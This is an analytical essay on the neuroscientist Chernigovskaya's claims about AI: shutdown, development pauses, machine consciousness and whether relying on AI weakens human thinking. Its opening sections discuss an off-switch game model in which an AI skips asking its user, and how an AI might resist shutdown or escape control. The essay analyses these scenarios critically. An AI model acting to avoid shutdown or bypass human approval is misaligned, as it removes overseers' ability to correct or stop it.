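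The assumption about shared knowledge bears directly on opacity. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, dropped it and found that an AI may do best to bypass even a perfectly rational person whose aims it shares. In their example an AI has some code for deleting files. Only the user knows whether the computer has the old or the new operating system, and only the AI knows which of the two the code suits. Both possibilities are equally likely in each case. The values of running the code are:

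| Operating system | Old code | New code |
|---|---|---|
| Old | +3 | −5 |
| New | −1 | +5 |

If the AI always asks, the user's best policy is to refuse on the old system and agree on the new one, for an average value of 1. The user does better, averaging 1.75, if the AI asks only about new code and runs old code without asking, since old code does little harm on a mismatched system. Garber and colleagues also found that giving the person more information can sometimes make the AI defer less, so openness is not guaranteed to help. But an AI that skips asking for this reason is still serving the user, and has not escaped anyone's control in the sense that worries Chernigovskaya.

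These models concern only whether an AI would have a reason to resist shutdown. It would also need the means to prevent it. Chernigovskaya said in 2023 that solar energy would be enough for an AI, but solar panels and computer chips wear out, and people currently make and replace them. An AI would have to take over that work or keep people from realizing they should stop doing it. She has not described how it would do either.

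Her claim is easier to defend if "shut AI down" refers to the technology as a whole. Anyone can download some capable models and run them on their own machines, so no single person or government could switch them all off. But the difficulty there is coordinating people, and it would exist even if every model stopped as soon as its owner asked.

### Pauses and rivals

Chernigovskaya also doubts that people would agree to stop developing AI. In both interviews with Lipich she discussed the March 2023 letter that asked all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, for at least six months. She attributed the letter to Elon Musk, who signed it, but the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit organisation, published it.

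She said in 2024 that many specialists had refused to sign because they wanted a total ban. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent American writer on the dangers of AI, did refuse because the letter asked for too little. But Emily Bender and several co-authors objected that it focused on hypothetical future dangers and neglected the harm AI was already doing.

She herself objected that even if some developers banned AI for themselves, a rival company would refuse to do so. She called the idea of giving up dangerous developments ridiculous, because someone will always continue. In 2023 she had also mentioned the suspicion that Musk was trying to hold back his competitors. He had registered his own AI company, xAI, about two weeks before the letter appeared.

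The leading laboratories did not pause, so she was right about the outcome. But the letter's supporters had anticipated the problem. The letter called for a pause that included all the main developers and that outsiders could verify, and it asked governments to impose one if the companies did not act quickly. Max Tegmark, the institute's president, later said that "no company can pause alone", as DailyAI reported. He agrees with Chernigovskaya that a company that stopped by itself would fall behind its competitors, but he sees this as a reason to make restraint apply to everyone, not as a reason why it will fail.

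A government could try to do that by law without halting all development. For example, it could require every leading laboratory to submit its models to outside testing, and block training that looked too dangerous. Such a law would deal with rivals in the same country, since none of them could lawfully carry on alone. A foreign rival could still use any delay to catch up, so much of Chernigovskaya's objection still applies. That does not make every limit futile. Countries have accepted inspections under the treaty that bans chemical weapons, although some have broken the ban. Whether something similar could work for AI depends on whether governments can detect and punish forbidden training.

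In March 2025 she spoke approvingly of people who advocate "global systems" to prevent a loss of control, but a rival who would ignore a pause could also ignore a global system. She did not say who would run one, what it would check or what it could forbid. She also recommended limiting AI to the tasks that people assign and making sure that people remain "the master in the house". She thought the work was too hard even for A-students and wanted society to support the most talented of them.

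There would be little point in her advice to train people to control AI if they were certain to be unable to stop it. Her claim about shutdown makes more sense as a warning that people will lose the ability to switch AI off unless they act, although she did not state that condition.

### Tool or progeny

Consciousness becomes essential when Chernigovskaya discusses what people might owe AI. At the Moscow conference in October 2024, she said she had no objection to AI as a tool. But if people create "progeny" for themselves, she expects "a moral and ethical crisis of unimaginable proportions" as soon as the machines acquire qualia, according to the account that St Petersburg University republished.

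Philosophers say that a being has moral status if its interests matter for its own sake. A hammer has none, so throwing it away does not wrong it. Chernigovskaya extends moral concern beyond people. In 2023 she said that humans are not the only ones who suffer and that people should not inflict needless suffering, and a year later she spoke of moral obligations to animals. If those obligations come from the capacity to feel, people would also have obligations to a machine that could suffer, whatever it was made of.

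Switching off an AI would then be a moral question as well as a technical one. For a conscious AI, it might be like sleep if the owner could restart it with its memory intact, and more like being killed if the owner erased it. Running thousands of copies, or making one do unpleasant work without rest, could be worse than either. Her remark that machines would start suing people was partly a joke, but a being with interests might need someone to represent them in court.

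Her choice between a tool and progeny leaves out two possibilities. An AI could have feelings and still be used as a tool, as a working horse is, and that would arguably be a worse moral problem than a machine accepted as progeny. An AI could also feel nothing and still escape control, which is the danger she describes when she argues from AI's capability and opacity. The crisis would not necessarily begin when machines acquired qualia, because people might not notice. They could mistreat a conscious system for years, or make sacrifices for one that felt nothing.

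Konstantin Anokhin, a neurophysiologist who works with Chernigovskaya on consciousness, spoke at the same conference. He directs the Institute for Advanced Brain Studies at Moscow State University. He had told RIA Novosti that artificial consciousness may be possible in future but that nobody should try to create it, because the consequences are unpredictable. He wants developers to concentrate on AI that remains unconscious.

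If they succeeded, they would avoid the moral crisis that Chernigovskaya fears. But they would need to know which designs produce consciousness, and she counts about 200 competing theories of it. A developer could follow one theory and still build a system that is conscious according to another. Even an AI that certainly felt nothing could have a goal, and therefore a reason to stop people from switching it off.

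## Her claim that relying on AI weakens thinking

Chernigovskaya also thinks AI can harm people who remain in full control of it, because they may stop thinking for themselves. She argued this in the March 2025 interview in which she said nobody would be able to shut AI down. She told St Petersburg University that AI is invaluable for large datasets and routine work, since it does not tire, works quickly and has a vast memory. For example, she thinks medicine should welcome its help with X-rays, because no doctor can examine and describe thousands of them.

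She objects to giving AI work that takes intelligence and creativity. If she lost the ability to think that way, she said, "it will be my own fault". She had read several articles in international journals, which she did not name, suggesting that people who hand complex tasks to AI may lose some of their own creative ability. She acknowledged that there had been little large-scale research. She called companies short-sighted for using AI to get faster results from their staff without considering the effects in five years.

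In the same interview she described an experience that had made her "very wary". The rector of a large Moscow university had asked DeepSeek who Chernigovskaya was. Within minutes it produced a detailed account of her teachers, her early work and how her interests had changed. She took it for a paper somebody had written about her. She said she would find it hard to write one like it about a colleague, because it takes a long time to work out which ideas a scientist took up and which they abandoned. She concluded that neural networks can analyse information as well as collect it, but she did not say whether she had checked the account for mistakes.

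The rector probably lost nothing by leaving this work to DeepSeek, because he only wanted to know who she was. A history student who left the same assignment to DeepSeek would have missed practice in reading sources. So whether a task is routine work or real thinking depends partly on who is doing it.

This is a problem for her medical example. She said in the same interview that a brilliant diagnostician's acumen comes from experience, not textbooks. A young radiologist gets that experience by looking at thousands of scans.

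Even experienced doctors may lose some skill after working with AI. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied 19 of them at four Polish centres that had introduced AI to help find growths in the bowel. In examinations done without AI, the doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, 28.4% of the time before the centres introduced it and 22.4% afterwards. The patients or the doctors' workload may also have changed, so AI was not necessarily the cause. But the decline is close to what Chernigovskaya fears, and it happened in the kind of work she is happy to delegate.

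### Experiments with students

The study that attracted most attention, *Your Brain on ChatGPT* by Kosmyna, Hauptmann and colleagues (2025), appeared three months after her interview. It divided 54 people into three equal groups, who wrote essays with ChatGPT, with a search engine or with no tools. According to The Decoder's *MIT study shows cognitive debt through ChatGPT*, most were students at five Boston-area universities, and they had 20 minutes for each essay. Each person wrote three essays over four months, and scalp electrodes recorded their brain activity as they wrote.

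The researchers measured connectivity, or how strongly signals from different parts of the scalp were linked. It was strongest in people who used no tools and weakest in those who used ChatGPT. PPC Land's *Study reveals concerning cognitive effects of using ChatGPT for essay writing* reports that 15 of the 18 ChatGPT users (83%) failed to quote what they had just written, compared with two people (11%) in each of the other groups. This is not surprising, since people have less reason to remember sentences that a program wrote for them.

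Only a fourth session tested whether the effect lasted. Eighteen participants returned and switched conditions, so those who had used ChatGPT now wrote without it. Their connectivity was weaker in two frequency bands, which Kosmyna and colleagues interpreted as a sign of lower engagement. They called the downside of relying on ChatGPT "cognitive debt", by analogy with technical debt, the extra work that later results from releasing software before it is ready.

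Critics have found several weaknesses in this evidence:

- The sample was small. Stanković, Hirche and colleagues (2026), in *Comment on* *Your Brain on ChatGPT*, calculated that a study of this design needed about 159 people.
- Kosmyna and colleagues ran up to 1,000 statistical tests on the brain recordings. At the usual threshold of 5%, about 50 of these would come out positive by chance even if ChatGPT had no effect. The paper mentions a correction for this but does not explain clearly how the researchers applied it.
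- In the fourth session people returned to topics they had already written about, which may draw on the brain differently. The neuroscientist Adam Green made this point in Scientific American's *Does Using ChatGPT Change Your Brain Activity?* He also noted that connectivity rose in people who switched to ChatGPT after writing unaided, the opposite of what he would have expected.
- Weaker connectivity may reflect attention, strategy or motivation. It does not show that somebody has become less able to write.

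On their website for *Your Brain on ChatGPT*, Kosmyna and colleagues call the study preliminary and warn that the results may not apply to other tasks or other AI models.

A much larger experiment, reported in *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024), measured what nearly 1,000 students at a Turkish high school had learned. PsyPost's *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning* describes four 90-minute sessions in about fifty mathematics classes in autumn 2023. Some students practised with only their notes and textbooks. Others also had GPT Base, which worked like ordinary ChatGPT, or GPT Tutor, which was instructed to protect learning by giving hints instead of answers. Afterwards, all the students took a test without AI.

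| Group | Practice results compared with students without AI | Results on the later test without AI |
|---|---|---|
| GPT Base | 48% better | 17% worse |
| GPT Tutor | 127% better | Little or no harm |

If a student who had practised without AI scored 60 out of 100, a similar student who had used GPT Base would score about 50. Students who could get answers from the program used it as what the researchers called a "crutch" and learned less from the exercises. Because the researchers assigned the tools at random, this is much stronger evidence of cause and effect than the essay study. The results for GPT Tutor also suggest that the harm depends on how the AI is set up. *Unlocking potential in underachieving learners*, a 2026 study of mentoring for disadvantaged students, similarly found that AI could help them manage their own learning when it was not allowed to supply answers.

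But the Turkish students failed to learn some mathematics, which they could presumably still learn, rather than losing an ability they already had. To show a lasting loss, researchers would have to test people's unaided performance before and after months of heavy AI use and compare them with similar people who had not used it. They would also have to retest them after a break from AI, since people can recover a rusty skill with practice.

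Newer research comes closer to measuring lasting effects. *PAUSE* (2026), a paper about a tool that helps people reflect on their use of AI, describes an analysis of 3.2 million exercises on a tutoring program over ten years. After ChatGPT appeared, students spent much less time on the kinds of problem that AI could solve for them, and they did worse on later supervised questions about the same material. This is evidence of a lasting gap in knowledge, but knowing less algebra does not necessarily mean that students have become worse at thinking.

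In *Thinking Less, Trusting More*, Choudhuri and colleagues (2026) suggested that students who delegate their work may get less practice, become less able to do it alone, and so delegate more. Their survey of 299 science and engineering students could not show whether anyone's abilities declined. They found that older students and more experienced AI users were not necessarily more careful. If this cycle does occur, Chernigovskaya's claim that the loss would be a person's own fault is too simple, because people may not notice that they are learning less.

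None of these studies tests her specific fear, the loss of creative ability. The nearest evidence in *PAUSE* is a 2024 experiment with novice designers. Those who used the image generator Midjourney produced less varied designs than those who used an image search or no aid, and often copied details from the AI's pictures. This shows an effect while people are using AI, but nobody tested whether the designers were less inventive afterwards.

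### Memory and "digital dementia"

Chernigovskaya worried about memory before she worried about chatbots. In the September 2024 interview that St Petersburg University republished, she repeated advice from the Russian neurophysiologist Natalia Bekhtereva, who told people to throw away their notebooks and learn every telephone number and appointment by heart. "Memory needs constant training," Chernigovskaya said, and she agreed that learning poems and music would help. But psychologists have generally found that practising one memory task does little for unrelated ones, so learning a poem may not make someone better at remembering appointments.

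She also said that people who stop writing by hand will not develop the corresponding areas of the brain in the same way. Her interviewer had asked about memory, but a change in the areas that control the hand would not in itself make anyone more forgetful. Chernigovskaya accepted that nobody could reverse the trend, and compared it to people giving up quills.

In her August 2026 lecture in Nizhny Novgorod, Chernigovskaya retold a story from Alexander Auzan, dean of economics at Moscow State University. According to НИА Нижний Новгород, Auzan had noticed that strong students could prepare a 72-slide presentation but, when asked about a contradiction between the eighth and tenth slides, no longer remembered what was on them. She connected this with the habit of keeping one's memory "in the pocket", on a phone.

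This is only an anecdote, and students may also have forgotten their slides before they had smartphones. But it shows why remembering some things still matters when people can look everything up. The students could have checked either slide in seconds, but they wouldn't think to do so unless they remembered enough of both to suspect a contradiction. This fits the distinction she drew in 2024 between information and knowledge, when she said that knowledge has a structure, includes an understanding of what causes what, and usually requires a teacher. People can also find false claims on the internet, such as that the Earth is flat and stands on a turtle.

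Alexander Maksimenko, a professor at the Higher School of Economics (HSE) in Moscow, is less worried about offloading. In Kommersant's *Мозг на аутсорсинге* (2026), he discussed the "Google effect", people's tendency to remember where to find a fact instead of the fact itself. He called this a strategy for saving effort rather than a form of decline. He also cited an experiment in which people's attention improved after two weeks without mobile internet, which suggests that some effects are reversible. He was more cautious about studies that link heavy digital media use with brain differences, because people with those differences may choose to use digital media more.

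The same article mentions "digital dementia", a phrase that the German psychiatrist Manfred Spitzer popularised in a 2012 book. It usually means that years of using digital devices damage memory and thinking. Chernigovskaya did not use the phrase in her 2024 or 2025 interview. *A meta-analysis of technology use and cognitive aging* (Benge and Scullin, 2025) tested this idea by combining 57 studies of 411,430 adults aged 50 and over, and found that technology use was associated with less cognitive impairment. According to epocrates' *Digital technology use tied to reduced cognitive decline in older adults* (2025), the odds of impairment were 58% lower among people who used the technology (odds ratio 0.42).

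Odds are different from risk. If 20% of people who do not use computers are impaired, their odds of impairment are 20 to 80, or 0.25. Multiplying by the odds ratio of 0.42 gives odds of 0.105, or a risk of 0.105 ÷ 1.105, which is about 9.5%. In this example, the risk would fall by slightly more than half.

That does not prove that computers protect the brain. The link remained after researchers accounted for education and income, according to UT Austin, but people may also stop using devices because their memory is failing. The participants grew up without the internet, as the Lifespan Research Institute points out, and most of the research predates chatbots. The research is good evidence against the general claim that digital technology causes dementia, but it offers little evidence about children who grow up asking AI for answers.

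### Proving who wrote an essay

Chernigovskaya's main practical proposal is for universities. In 2024 she criticised a suggestion to let students use GPT for up to 40% of a paper. She said that no one could establish the percentage, and that a student accused of exceeding it would sue. She could sense when a student had not written a paper, but she could not prove it. She therefore wanted to ban such papers altogether, and asked whether anyone would want treatment from a doctor whose student work came from AI.

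She is mostly right about proof. A teacher may find an invented reference or a sentence left over from the chatbot's reply, but a text without such traces does not show who wrote it. AI detectors only estimate a probability. Suppose students use AI to write 200 of 1,000 essays, and a detector catches 90% of those but also flags 5% of the honest ones. It will flag 180 AI essays and 40 honest ones, so nearly one in five accusations will be false. This also undermines her ban, because a university could not enforce it from the text alone.

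Her solution, which she recommended in both interviews, is an oral defence. Examiners would ask questions that require understanding as well as recall. In 2025 she said it would then "quickly become evident" if candidates had not written their dissertations themselves.

An oral defence can show whether a student understands a paper, but not who wrote it. A student might do well after carefully studying a dissertation that AI wrote, or do badly defending their own work because of nerves or a poor memory, as Auzan's students might have done. Examiners also can't tell from a conversation whether a student can build a long argument in writing. For that they would need a supervised written exam or drafts from different stages of the work.

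These limits matter less if the purpose is to find out what students have learned. *Could ChatGPT get an engineering degree?* (2024) likewise recommends a return to in-person exams for courses that mainly test factual knowledge. For unsupervised work, it advises teachers to assume that students will use AI. Time is a bigger obstacle to Chernigovskaya's proposal. Giving 300 students 20 minutes each would take one examiner 100 hours, so oral defences are easier to arrange for dissertations than for weekly essays.

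### The debate in Russia

Several Russian public figures expressed similar fears in 2026, often in stronger terms. In August the psychologist Evstigneev warned in Moscow 24's *Психолог Евстигнеев* (2026) of a "dystrophy of thinking" among schoolchildren. In September Mikhail Shvydkoi, the president's representative for international cultural cooperation, told RIA Novosti that neural networks were leading to the degradation of human consciousness. A day later the linguist Maxim Krongauz made a narrower prediction, telling the same agency that people who talk a lot with AI may lose depth, subtext and irony in their speech. Researchers could test his prediction by comparing people's conversations over several years, but Shvydkoi's claim about consciousness would be much harder to test.

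Others think AI could strengthen thinking. Vladislav Lektorsky chairs the Academy of Sciences council on which Chernigovskaya has an advisory role. In June he told RIA Novosti that schools could use AI to teach independent thinking by setting tasks whose answers AI systems do not contain. Such tasks are becoming harder to find now that AI can solve research problems in mathematics. Teachers could still ask pupils to interview a grandparent or measure something in the school yard, because AI cannot access the answer until somebody collects it.

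Sergei Shevelyukhin, who teaches at HSE, expects AI to widen the differences between people. He said in October, in Govorit Moskva's *В ВШЭ назвали искусственный интеллект инструментом для развития мышления* (2026), that working with AI makes people notice how they think. He thinks those who make the effort will become cleverer and the rest more stupid, but he offered no data. The Turkish experiment suggests that the tool's design matters as well as the user's character, since students from the same school did much better on the final test after using GPT Tutor than after using GPT Base.

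The government has adopted some of the same language. On 9 October Deputy Prime Minister Dmitry Chernyshenko named the preservation of skills as one of four principles for using AI in science and education, RIA Novosti reported. Chernigovskaya's warnings can make her position sound more extreme than it is, because she also wants people to use AI in research and medicine.

### Children online and brain–computer interfaces

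She takes a similar view of the internet. In 2024 she called a ban useless and recommended limiting children's time online, directing them to reliable sites and explaining the dangers. She compared the web to a rubbish dump where a child could be poisoned. She also said that social networks help lonely and sick people, and that some computer games develop quick thinking.

Most of her examples of manipulation involved people, such as a 72-year-old criminal who pretends to be a 12-year-old boy, or someone who fakes a video of a child's parents. She said little about the algorithms that choose what users see. These often favour whatever keeps people watching, so a child can spend hours on a reliable site without meeting an impostor, and warnings about strangers will not protect them from that.

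Chernigovskaya is less worried about brain–computer interfaces, which turn brain signals into commands for a device, when doctors use them for treatment. She praised the work of Alexander Kaplan at Moscow State University, who develops technology for people who cannot communicate after a severe stroke or head injury. This is consistent with her view of AI, because such a device restores an ability patients have lost instead of replacing one they could use.

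She dismissed the idea of a portable mind-reading scanner as unnecessary and dangerous, and did not believe anyone would build one. She said she could tell from a brain scan that somebody was probably listening to music, but not whether it was Mozart or the German metal band Rammstein. In 2023, however, a team at the University of Texas at Austin used AI to reconstruct the gist of stories people were hearing or silently imagining. The method required a full-size scanner and about 16 hours of recordings from each participant, who could defeat it by thinking about something else.
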